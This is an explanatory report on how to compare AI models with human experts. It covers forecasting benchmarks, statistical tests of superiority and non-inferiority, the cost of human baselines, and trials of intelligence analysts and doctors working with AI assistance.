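In January 2026, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds reported in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that superforecasters still led models by 0.017. They estimated that models would draw level in November 2026, with a 95 percent confidence interval from January 2026 to November 2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from the company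 Cassi AI, had also overtaken the superforecasters on market questions.

The institute was fairly careful, writing that the results were more consistent with the models matching humans than beating them. Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that two groups are equal. The stronger objections concern what the human score represents.

### A human score from 2024

The newest models and the superforecasters have not answered any of the same questions, so the institute compares them by adjusting each score for the difficulty of the question. On market questions, it subtracts the market's squared error from the forecaster's. If the market put the probability of an event at 70 percent and the event happened, the market's error is 0.09. A forecaster who put it at 80 percent has an error of 0.04, and so beats the market by 0.05.

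*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) recalculated these figures in August 2026. The superforecasters beat the market by 0.017 on the 57 of their market questions that had resolved, and Cassi's system beat it by 0.022 on its own, later questions. The comparison assumes that beating the market by a given amount is equally hard on both sets of questions.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* calls the human score a frozen snapshot of people who worked under unusual conditions. The company's earlier post, *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, says even its smallest commissions use at least 16 superforecasters per question, who can update their forecasts as news arrives. The post also says the 2024 participants didn't work in teams. That overlooks the group stage, though a few days of discussion is much less than the company's clients would get. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in showing that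 people are still ahead, but anyone can check these points against the paper.

The institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable with time, and it relies mainly on the difficulty adjustment to address this. The adjustment seems to have worked reasonably well so far. Dominus found that forecasters generally do better against the market when the market is unsure, which could have favoured whichever side had more of those questions. Correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions changed their advantage over the market only slightly, from 0.0173 to 0.0179.

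The markets may have improved since 2024, perhaps because bots now trade on them, but that correction can't show whether they have. If they have, beating them is harder than it was, and the old human score is too favorable. The superforecasters may also have improved, particularly if they now use language models in their work.

The institute's published scores are also easy to misread. It converts them to an index on which 100 is perfect and 50 is what someone would get by always answering 50 percent. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts. The later market questions were harder, and the index changes with the average difficulty of the whole pool. A reader who compared a model's August score with the superforecasters' April score would underrate the model.

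New human forecasts would settle much of this. The institute promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December.

### One model or a crowd

The median of several forecasts is usually more accurate than a typical individual forecast, because people's errors partly cancel out. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 update therefore objected to comparing a single model with a crowd's median, and proposed comparing one model with one superforecaster, or a crowd of models with a crowd of people. This objection implies that the human score was too hard to beat, which is the opposite of Good Judgment's objection.

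This objection applies less to today's leading systems, because Cassi's system combines forecasts from several models and xAI's entry in the January results averaged eight forecasts from Grok. But the median of eight superforecasters is still an unnecessarily high bar for an agency where a single analyst writes the port forecast.

Metaculus deals with both objections by collecting new human forecasts each season and matching a team of professionals against a team of bots. It uses a different scoring system, in which 0 means that the two teams did equally well and a negative score means that the bots did worse:

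| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically significant lead for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

When Good Judgment replied to the institute in July 2026, it praised Metaculus for keeping its human scores up to date and pointed out that the professionals had won by a large margin. That argument was soon outdated. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), published in September, reports that the professionals' lead had nearly disappeared in the spring results. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports an even closer result between ten professionals and the ten best bots. The best individual professionals are still ahead, with four of the ten beating every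 bot.

The two tests use different questions, people and scoring methods, but both now put the leading systems about level with very good human forecasters. This makes it less likely that ForecastBench's result is due only to its old human score. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) considers language models close to the best forecasters on social and political questions, after arguing a year earlier that they couldn't compete. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, so there are commercial interests on this side too.

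### How much of the answer the market supplies

Every ForecastBench market question comes with the market's price from ten days before the forecasts are due. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* (October 2025) that several models copied this price. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

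Dominus worked out how far copying would get a forecaster on the 0–100 index. These are the figures for August 2026:

| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| Someone who always answers 50 percent | 50 |
| The institute's standard model runs, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same runs, with the price | 68.1 |
| Someone who copies the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters, 2024 | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

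Copying the market price is therefore enough to close most of the gap between a coin flip's score and the top score in the table. Of the 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the price they had seen. None did significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

The institute itself reported the copying. It told Dominus that entrants on the main leaderboard can look things up, so they should be judged against the current market price. Under this scoring, an entrant that only copies the price can't rank above the market. The superforecasters had the price too, and one of them wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right". Their access to it counters the charge that the models had an unfair advantage, but doesn't show how either group would do without a price.

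An agency often has to work without a market price, because nobody may be trading on whether this port will close. The worrying 51.5 in the table comes from basic prompts without news searches, across models of different ages, so it doesn't show what a system like Cassi's could do with the four reports and no price. In January, letting Cassi's system revise forecasts that differed from the market price improved its score by nearly 0.01, roughly half of the superforecasters' lead at the time.

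Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market and its output listed market trackers as a major input. The company, which sells forecasts, says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. An agency would have more reason to rely on that comparison if an independent party had made it.

An agency can cheaply test whether a model's forecasts depend on market prices by writing questions that no market covers, blocking access to betting sites, and giving the questions to its analysts and the model at the same time. It would then also have scores for its own analysts, whom neither ForecastBench nor Metaculus has tested as a group. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that forecasting scores mean little in absolute terms until they include people whose ability readers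 already understand, such as CIA analysts.

The claims that models match superforecasters and that superforecasters beat analysts are not enough to fill this gap by showing that models beat analysts. The second claim depends on the 30 percent claim, which is not supported as stated. The forecasters in the public tests also had no access to intelligence such as an intercepted call about the port, and that access should be analysts' main advantage.

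### What forecast scores leave out

A forecast of 85 percent gets the same Brier score whether it is based on the word of an official who has seen the draft order or on a report that the model made up. Invented evidence should make a forecaster less accurate over hundreds of questions, but a minister reading one page about one port needs to know what that page is based on. Of the nine tradecraft standards, forecast scores mainly test accuracy and part of how an analyst expresses uncertainty.

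Scoring a forecast against the outcome also leaves its explanation unscored. The superforecasters in ForecastBench gave reasons and listed useful web pages, but neither affects their place on the leaderboard. A policymaker who hopes to keep the port open needs to know why the minister wants to close it and what might change the minister's mind. Two forecasters who both say 85 percent could give the policymaker opposite advice on those questions.

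ForecastBench doesn't test whether a model can choose a good question. So far it has used only yes-or-no questions that people or programs had already put into a form that can be scored. Good Judgment says that in its trials, language models proposed questions that relied on nonexistent data, had ambiguous criteria, or missed the political context that would make the answer useful. The company gives no figures and doesn't say how often its own staff make the same mistakes. In an intelligence agency, choosing the question might be more valuable than forecasting the answer. For example, a forecast of whether a government will close a port is of little use if the government plans to leave the port open and arrest the ships' crews.

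Intelligence services also have to warn about events that nobody has asked about, and answering other people's questions doesn't test that ability. An agency could test it by asking analysts and the model, at the start of a quarter, to each list the ten developments in a region that most deserve attention, with a probability for each. At the end of the quarter, it could score those probabilities and count how many of the region's major events each list included. Limiting the lists to ten would stop anyone from scoring well by warning about everything. This test would again need graders, because a panel would have to decide which events were major before seeing the lists.

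## Deciding whether a measured difference is real

Suppose the agency adds 19 more cases to the port question. Twelve analysts and a model each write an assessment of all 20 cases, and graders score each one from 0 to 1. The model averages 0.62 and the analysts average 0.58. This 0.04 lead could mean the model is better at this work, but it could also disappear if the agency repeated the test with different cases and analysts.

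### Where chance comes in

Some cases suit a model better than others. If several of the 20 cases depend on shipping law, a model trained on a lot of it will score higher than it would on another 20. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* separates a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. An intelligence agency nearly always wants to know the accuracy across the wider population, because it won't face the same cases again. That estimate is less certain, so a difference between two models can be statistically significant on the fixed set but not in the wider population.

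A test has fewer independent cases than questions if many of the questions share the same material. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined a reading test that asks many questions about each passage. Treating those questions as independent understated the standard error, the usual measure of chance variation in an average, by a factor of three. MA-Bench's 1,257 rubric items belong to only ten crises, so for estimating chance variation it is closer to a test with ten cases than one with 1,257.

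The choice of experts can matter just as much. In *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception*, three radiologists looked for a bowel disorder in children's X-rays. They correctly cleared 55, 87.2 and 89 percent of the X-rays without it, while the AI cleared 81.7 percent. The radiologists' average of 77.1 percent was significantly lower than the AI's score, but two of the three scored higher than the AI, by margins that were not significant. With a different first radiologist, the average might well have been higher than the AI's score.

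Disagreement among graders also makes the measured gap between the model and the analysts vary more, at random, from case to case, even if the same panel grades every answer.

A model can also write a good page and then a poor one from the same prompt. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing test results, one model's scores on two runs of the same test can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Averaging several runs on each case reduces this variation. In Miller's example with right-or-wrong questions, four runs per question halve the variance of the average score, but even unlimited runs would remove only two-thirds of it. The rest comes from the choice of questions, so an agency that runs the model three times on each of 20 cases still has a sample of only 20 cases.

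### An interval for the difference

The agency first subtracts the analysts' average score from the model's on each case. The 20 differences average 0.04. Suppose their standard deviation, which measures how widely they are spread, is 0.18. The model might be 0.25 ahead on the port question and 0.15 behind on the next case. The standard error of the average difference is then:

Standard error = standard deviation ÷ √(number of cases) = 0.18 ÷ √20 = 0.040

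A 95 percent confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the average (2.09 for 20 cases), so here it runs from −0.04 to +0.12. If the agency repeated the test many times with new cases, about 95 percent of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true difference.

The interval would be wider if the model and the analysts had worked on different cases. Hard cases tend to be hard for everyone, and subtracting scores case by case removes that shared difficulty. Suppose the model's scores and the analysts' scores each have a standard deviation of 0.20 across cases, with a correlation of 0.6. The differences then have a standard deviation of 0.18. If the analysts had done 20 cases that the model never saw, the interval would have been about −0.09 to +0.17.

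### Superiority, equivalence and non-inferiority

What the agency can claim from an interval depends on which of three questions it asked. Two of them need a margin, the largest difference that it is prepared to tolerate. *Through the looking glass*, a guide to medical trials, defines equivalence by whether a confidence interval lies within the margin, and an interval can settle the other two questions in much the same way. With a margin of 0.05, the definitions are:

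- The model is superior if the whole interval lies above 0.
- The model is equivalent if the whole interval lies between −0.05 and +0.05. Researchers usually use a 90 percent interval for this.
- The model is non-inferior if the whole interval lies above −0.05.

A non-inferior model may be slightly worse than the analysts, but the data make a shortfall of more than 0.05 unlikely. These are the results for three versions of the invented test, all with the same average lead of 0.04:

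| Version of the test | 95% interval | Superior? | Non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cases | −0.04 to +0.12 | Not shown | Yes |
| 10 cases | −0.09 to +0.17 | Not shown | Not shown |
| 20 cases, treating the 12 analysts as a sample | −0.06 to +0.14 | Not shown | Not shown |

Non-inferiority is usually the right question when an agency is considering giving a task to a model. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about replacing human graders. Models are much cheaper than people, so a small loss in performance may be acceptable, and a model can fail an equivalence test by being too good. In the 20-case test, for example, the 90 percent interval is about −0.03 to +0.11, and the model fails to show equivalence only because it might be more than 0.05 better than the analysts.

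An agency can also test for superiority. *Prospective Multi-Site Validation of AI to Detect Tuberculosis and Chest X-Ray Abnormalities* compared an AI system with ten radiologists and set a non-inferiority margin of 5 percent in advance. It tested for superiority only where the system had first passed the non-inferiority test.

Even then, superiority may not mean much in practice. *Non-inferiority versus superiority drug claims* (Ganju and Rom, 2017) points out that a treatment can be statistically superior by less than the non-inferiority margin. With a margin of 0.05, if the interval for the model's lead were +0.01 to +0.04, the model would be superior, but the analysts would also be non-inferior to the model. An agency that would accept a model scoring 0.05 below the analysts has little reason to give weight to a lead smaller than that.

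### Why "no significant difference" is not parity

With ten cases, the interval includes zero, so the agency could truthfully report no significant difference between the model and its analysts. But the interval is also consistent with the model being 0.09 worse. With four cases, the interval would widen to about −0.25 to +0.33, and the difference would still not be significant. Finding no significant difference therefore doesn't establish parity, because a very small test is likely to produce that result even if the model is worse.

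Medical researchers have often mistaken the lack of a significant difference for evidence of equivalence. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 reports from the 1990s that investigated or concluded equivalence. In 59 of them, researchers claimed equivalence on that basis. Only 23 percent of the reports used a suitable test with a margin fixed beforehand. The same caution applies to ForecastBench's finding that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

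*PieArena* (2026), which tests models on negotiation, handles a non-significant result better. In one exercise with a sample of 40, a model and people with some negotiation training did about equally well. The paper reports that the test had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.465 standard deviations, so readers can see that it could easily have missed a difference half that large. The paper also reports that the data were about three times as likely if the two sides were equal as if they differed, which is moderate evidence of parity.

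A non-inferiority test offers no protection if the agency chooses the margin after seeing the result. The ten-case test fails with a margin of 0.05 but passes with 0.10. *Equivalence and noninferiority trials*, a guide to drug trials, therefore asks researchers to specify and justify the margin in advance. The agency should likewise set its margin before the graders start.

According to the same guide, the margin should be smaller than a cautious estimate of the established treatment's advantage over a placebo. For an agency, the closest equivalent to a placebo is probably an untrained person. In CyberMetric, people with cybersecurity experience scored 75 percent and people without it scored 47, so a 5-point margin would be small compared with the 28-point gap. But if untrained people scored only 4 points below analysts, they too could pass a non-inferiority test with that margin.

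A poor test can make a model look non-inferior. If graders reward headings, or the cases are so easy that everyone does well, good and bad analysts will get similar scores. The confidence interval for the difference between the model and the experts will then be narrow and close to zero, and adding cases will only make it narrower. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* lists this lack of sensitivity, along with small samples, among the reasons why failing to find a difference isn't enough to show non-inferiority. Including a few assessments by untrained people would show whether the test can detect differences that matter.

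Researchers sometimes base the margin on how much people disagree. Omar and colleagues let a model replace one grader on a panel if it increases the panel's disagreement by no more than 10 percent. They tried 18 models on 20 datasets, and the models passed in 95 of 201 pairings, even with the best prompt for each. The approach is reasonable when graders disagree because the material is ambiguous. But disagreement caused by careless grading also widens the margin, so an agency should find out why its graders disagree before adopting this approach.

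### Treating the analysts as a sample

The 20-case interval of −0.04 to +0.12 treats the twelve analysts as fixed, so it describes how the model would compare with those same twelve people on new cases. If the agency employs hundreds of analysts and wants to compare the model with all of them, it also has to allow for the possibility that a different twelve would have scored differently.

Suppose the analysts' average scores have a standard deviation of 0.10. The standard error from the choice of analysts is 0.10 ÷ √12 = 0.029. To combine it with the standard error from the choice of cases, the agency squares both, adds them and takes the square root:

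√(0.040² + 0.029²) = 0.050

The scores haven't changed, but the agency is now making a broader claim, so the interval widens to about −0.06 to +0.14 and the model no longer passes the non-inferiority test.

Adding cases can't remove this uncertainty. With twelve analysts and unlimited cases, the interval would still be about −0.02 to +0.10, which is enough to show non-inferiority but not superiority. If the model's true lead is 0.04, the agency would need more than two dozen analysts to show superiority, however many cases it used.

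Published intervals often omit this source of chance. *MSK-LLaVA* (2026), which tested an AI system for finding fractures with three doctors, explicitly limits its inferences to those doctors. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how efficiently models design machine-learning experiments. They report that experts need 2.3 times as much computing as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score. The interval, from 1.15 to 4.37, accounts for the choice of tasks and for repeated runs, but not for the choice of experts. At least two experts tried each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. More experts would probably have raised that baseline, because the best of five attempts tends to beat the best of two.

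A study's results can also generalise to new people but not to new cases. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) estimates how often an AI system would agree with a future pathologist similar to the five who took part, on slides from the same five patients. The paper makes clear that this estimate isn't evidence about other patients. An agency's claim about analysts and assessments in general needs evidence that the result holds for both new analysts and new assessments.

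### What baselines cost

Before recruiting anyone, the agency should work out how large a test it needs. If the model and the analysts were equally good, a 20-case test would show non-inferiority only about one time in five, even ignoring the chance variation in which analysts are chosen. Showing it four times in five would take about 100 cases. Smaller margins require many more cases. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) used a margin of 2 percentage points for its equivalence tests on a law school admission exam. The official exam's 77 questions were too few for this margin, so the tests used a set of 1,037.

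People's time soon becomes the main expense. If an assessment takes three hours, twelve analysts writing 20 each need 720 hours in total, or 18 working weeks for one person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by the research organisation METR, used over 800 human attempts that took 2,529 hours in total. Even so, 21 of its 169 tasks relied on researchers' estimates of how long a person would take. One of the study's authors wrote in a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* that METR had spent more than $150,000 collecting human results.

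Jaffe and Sherburn put the average cost of an expert's attempt at $9,123, compared with $282 for the best model's. Baselines can cost much less if the participants are paid less. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a test of AI agents that gather and organise information from the web, has no controlled human baseline, but the researchers estimate that one would cost $4,950, with one person on each of 110 tasks, at three hours a task and $15 an hour. At the $119 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn used for experts, the same work would cost about $39,000.

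### Cheaper designs

An agency can save money by having people do only some of the cases. In *APEX-Agents* (2026), a set of tasks from banking, consulting and law, experts who hadn't written or reviewed the tasks did 96 of them, a fifth of the total, in an average of 1.37 hours each. Their work exposed minor problems in about 10 percent of the tasks. The team then looked for the same problems in the rest and fixed them.

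A subset is good for finding such faults but much less useful for measuring a small difference. If the analysts did only 5 of the 20 cases, the interval would be about −0.18 to +0.26. METR's author made a similar point to a reader who had reanalysed the study's results using only its most private tasks. Cutting the tasks from 170 to 32 makes the error bars about 2.3 times as wide. The agency should pick the subset at random, because choosing the shortest cases would save time but might favour one side.

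The agency could instead spread the same number of assessments over more cases. Twelve analysts who each do 20 cases write 240 assessments, which is also enough for 60 cases with four randomly assigned analysts each. Assuming that an analyst's scores vary by about 0.20 from case to case for reasons peculiar to that analyst and case, the interval for analysts in general would shrink from [−0.06, +0.14] to about [−0.04, +0.12], which passes the non-inferiority test. But someone would have to write 40 more cases, each with its own reports and rubric.

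This design suits tests whose questions already exist. *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning* (2026) randomly assigned 1,737 questions to 300 medical students, so that six students answered each question and each student had to answer only a small part of the test.

Assigning one person to each case covers the most cases for a given amount of work. But the agency then can't tell whether a low score reflects a hard case or a weak analyst, or learn how much analysts disagree about the same evidence. This design may also require many cases. *Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction* (2026) planned to compare human readers of medical scans with a model built to perform like them. With one reader per case, four readers would have to read at least 640 cases to show similarity within a margin of 0.1.

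Once an agency has a baseline, it can compare later models with it without having the experts repeat the test. *An International Non-Inferiority Study for the Benchmarking of AI* compared eight commercial AI models with 204 radiologists who had read a set of images once. The group was large enough to compare the AI with subgroups of radiologists too. On mammograms, the radiologists as a whole were more accurate than the AI, but the AI was non-inferior to the least experienced of them. An agency that could compare a model with several groups of experts should choose the group that matters to it before seeing the scores.

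Reusing a baseline repeats any error in it. If the twelve analysts happened to score 0.03 lower than their colleagues would have, every later model gets an undeserved 0.03 advantage over the baseline. Testing one version after another also makes it more likely that an inadequate one will pass by luck. The cases may leak into a model's training data, and they eventually become too easy. METR's *February 2026 progress report* says that the best models could do almost all of even its expanded set of software tasks. The analysts' old scores remain valid for the old cases, but to learn anything more, the agency needs harder cases and new human scores for them.

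### What to disclose

NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI bodies, says that human baselines should themselves be statistically robust. A reader can check this only if the evaluators describe how they produced the baseline. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, sets out what they should include, and most of it would suit intelligence work:

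| Topic | Minimum | For full credit |
|---|---|---|
| People | How many took part, their field and their qualifications or experience | How the team recruited them, and any likely bias |
| Results | A suitable summary of the human scores | The uncertainty in those scores, why the team chose that summary, and any important differences from the model's test |
| Conditions | Time allowed, and resources such as internet access | Incentives, time actually spent, and any problems during the test |
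| No human baseline | Why there isn't one, and another way to interpret the model's score | Details that support the reason, such as a rough cost, and the weaknesses of the alternative comparison |

The standard anticipates two main reasons for having no baseline. Collecting one would be infeasible because of cost, law or safety, or it would be uninformative, for example because weaker models already do far better than experts. Evaluators might instead ask a panel of specialists which scores would be worrying, or compare the model with a stronger one. The standard warns that relying on comparisons between models can hide how capable all of them have become.

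The standard calls for a measure of uncertainty but doesn't specify that it must account for the choice of people, so an intelligence agency should also say whether its interval does. The agency should publish the average difference with its interval, because separate intervals for the model and the analysts don't show how much precision came from using the same cases. The standard already calls for developers to disclose which results would have changed their conclusions and whether they registered this in advance. For an agency, that would include the non-inferiority margin and the date it was set.

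Reed, McCaslin and Righetti helped write the standard. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), they compared it with three companies' reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports appeared in spring 2025, before the standard existed, and each included a version of the same virology test. Google's report gave labelled confidence intervals for that test but no human scores, while the other two gave human scores but no labelled confidence intervals. None of the reports gave readers everything they needed to judge whether the model differed from the experts by more than chance.

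Reed and colleagues then added published expert scores to Google's results. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than the experts on three of the six tests and was "plausibly within the margin of error" on the other three. On those three, the model may have been level with the experts or somewhat worse.

The first comparison may not be fair in every case either. The experts had taken a harder version of the virology test, in which they had to identify every correct option, while Gemini had to pick only one. This could make a large difference, since OpenAI's o3 scored 59 percent on the easier version and 44 percent on the harder one, although the questions also differed slightly. Reed and colleagues chose these reports partly because they were unusually detailed, so other companies' reports from that spring probably contained even less information.

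## Testing analysts who work with a model

Even if a larger test confirmed that the model's 0.62 beats the analysts' 0.58, the agency wouldn't know how well its analysts do when they use the model. Officials most often describe analysts and models working together. The CIA's planned AI "coworkers" would draft judgments for analysts to edit. According to SCSP, technical experts now work directly with US military commands to deploy tools such as the chatbot ChatDIA in as little as three months. The two separate scores don't show whether an analyst who edits the model's page about the port is more likely to catch an invented source or delete the best paragraph.

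### A trial with three arms

The agency can find out by running a trial with three conditions: analysts alone, the model alone, and analysts with the model. All three use the same cases, and the same graders mark the results without knowing which condition they came from.

With 12 analysts and 20 cases, each analyst could do ten cases with the model and ten without it, assigned at random. If analysts chose for themselves, they might save the model for the cases they found hardest, which would make it look less useful than it is. The order of the cases should also be random, because people improve with practice and then get tired. When working without the model, analysts should still have all their usual resources.

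Comparing the two human arms gives the uplift, the change in people's performance when they have the model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term because it implies an improvement, and the change can be negative. Comparing assisted analysts with the model alone shows what the analysts add. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) uses "augmentation" for a team that beats the person alone and "synergy" for one that beats both the person and the AI. Other researchers call the second result complementarity. Here are three ways the invented trial could turn out, given scores of 0.58 for analysts alone and 0.62 for the model alone:

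| Analysts with the model | Compared with analysts alone | Compared with the model alone | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.68 | +0.10 | +0.06 | The team beats both |
| 0.60 | +0.02 | −0.02 | The model helps the analysts, but their changes lower its score |
| 0.55 | −0.03 | −0.07 | The team is worse than either |

An agency that ran only the two human arms would count the middle result as a success. That may be right if a person has to approve every assessment anyway, or if an analyst might prevent a rare but disastrous error that barely affects the average. But the agency should know that the analysts it pays are making the typical page slightly worse.

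### How often the team does worse than the model

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues that combined 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two alone. Compared with the better of the two, teams gained 0.46 where the person was stronger and lost 0.54 where the AI was stronger. A weaker partner can still help, but only if the team can tell when to overrule the stronger one.

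Some teams of people and models do outperform both the people alone and the model alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people and a language model decided how much stock to order. The team scored 0.534, about 10 percent higher than the better of the two working alone, which scored 0.484. The people and the model also had recommendations from a conventional algorithm when they worked alone, so the "human-only" condition was not really unaided.

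A study of doctors shows in more detail how a team can fall behind. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 doctors answer 16 dermatology questions each. The doctors answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with its sources, and could change their minds. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The published counts also make it possible to work out how the model did by itself on the same 736 decisions:

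| | Correct |
|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 70.8% |
| Doctors with the model | 82.6% |
| Model alone | 87.5% |
| At least one of the two right at first | 94.0% |

The doctors would have done better by always accepting the model's answer, and better still by accepting it only when it was right. In 171 decisions the doctor was wrong at first and the model was right, and the doctor failed to adopt the right answer in 61 of them. In another 48 the doctor was right at first and the model was wrong, and the doctor gave up the right answer in 17 of them. The doctors therefore lost more correct answers by trusting the model too little than by trusting it too much.

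The model may have led partly because it had seen the questions in training, since they came from public benchmarks. Every doctor also got a second look at each question, which might by itself explain some of their improvement. A comparison group that reconsidered its answers without the model would have shown how much.

### Trials with intelligence staff

Very few trials of this kind involve intelligence work. In *Governing Automated Strategic Intelligence*, Kruus, Thakur and colleagues (2025) ran an uplift study of models that could combine satellite images, phone-location traces, social media and documents. They call the study "preliminary", so it only weakly supports their larger claim that such models appear to be on track to automate strategic analysis.

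A German experiment is more informative about analysts' daily work. In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned soldiers from a master's programme in intelligence to work with or without a tool called deepCOM. The tool uses a language model to answer questions and summarise articles, and it also labels names, places and dates. The group without it had the same screen with an ordinary keyword search. Fourteen soldiers with the tool and 15 without it completed the test.

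All the soldiers had 30 minutes and the same 50 news articles about the 2017 poison gas attack in Khan Shaykhun, Syria. About a third of the articles were directly useful, a third mentioned the attack only in passing, and the rest were distractions. Western governments said that the Syrian air force had dropped the gas, while Syria, Russia and Iran said that a conventional bomb had hit a rebel store of the gas. The soldiers first answered factual and analytical questions, citing a source for each answer. They then judged how likely various claims were and how confident they felt.

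Soldiers with the tool scored significantly higher overall, and their probability estimates were closer to those of seven experienced analysts. They did better on questions with short factual answers, such as who controlled the town, but not significantly better on three sets of questions that needed longer arguments. Nitzl and colleagues conclude that the tool becomes less useful as questions become more complex and ambiguous. That is plausible, but with so few soldiers the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Two of the three sets also came late in the test, when both groups were running out of time.

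The tool's search function failed both trick questions. One was which other nations took part in the US air strike that followed the attack. The answer was none, but the search always found a passage that seemed to supply an answer. An analyst needs to know when the reports don't answer the question, so an agency should include questions like these in its own trial.

The experiment had no model-only arm, so it can't show whether the soldiers improved on what the tool would have produced alone. The seven analysts aren't a baseline for the soldiers, because their answers served as the answer key and they had no time limit. Nitzl and colleagues compare the analysts' average of 3 hours and 49 minutes with the soldiers' 30 minutes and infer that AI can save time, but the soldiers without the tool also stopped after 30 minutes.

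Trials with working analysts are feasible. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) recruited 32 analysts employed by the US government for *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images*. Each analyst judged 40 images, had half an hour of training in spotting AI-generated ones, and then judged 40 more. The researchers randomized which set of images each analyst saw first, so they could compare scores on the same image before and after training. Accuracy rose from 72 percent by 9 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 2.7 to 15.4).

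That trial tested training rather than an AI assistant, but an agency could adapt its design, which took 90 minutes of each analyst's time. All the analysts received the training at the midpoint, so practice could explain part of the gain. A trial of an assistant can avoid this problem if half the analysts start with the model and half start without it. It may also give an imprecise estimate, because even 2,544 judgments from 32 analysts left a wide interval around the size of the effect, and written assessments take far longer than images.

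### Trusting the model too much or too little

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines over-reliance as relying on language models beyond their warranted capabilities, for example by accepting wrong answers. The opposite mistake, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, is called algorithm aversion. Analysts can make both mistakes often without their average score showing it.

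The largest experiment in a national security setting used members of the public. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide within seconds whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then got advice attributed to an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate was 25 percent for people with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most.

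Horowitz and Kahn interpret the curve as aversion among novices, over-reliance among people who know a little, and better judgment among those who know a lot. But they counted every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. Participants got an average of only 2.65 of five practice rounds right, hardly better than guessing, so accepting advice may often have been sensible. The curve shows who is most easily swayed, but those people don't necessarily rely on AI too much.

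A later study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), measured responses to correct and incorrect AI advice separately. It gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. The two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44 and 45 percent of trials.

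Those last two figures probably overstate aversion. The paper says they cover trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But the cadets did about 1,180 easier trials, of which roughly 44 percent, or 519, came with AI advice, and the analysis includes 516. So it seems to include nearly all the trials with AI advice, even those in which the cadet was already right and had no reason to switch. The same problem lowers the figures for over-reliance. The paper uses a statistical model to estimate that, when the advice was wrong, 8.3 percent of cadets and 18.2 percent of the public would switch to it.

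The cadets still come out ahead, and the paper suggests that their training may be the reason. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, so greater familiarity with AI may also have helped. Neither group resembles an analyst who spends a morning working with a model's fluent draft. But job experience doesn't guarantee protection against wrong advice. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a 2023 experiment in which radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80 percent to between 20 and 45 percent when a supposed AI gave them wrong advice. It misled the more experienced radiologists too, though less often.

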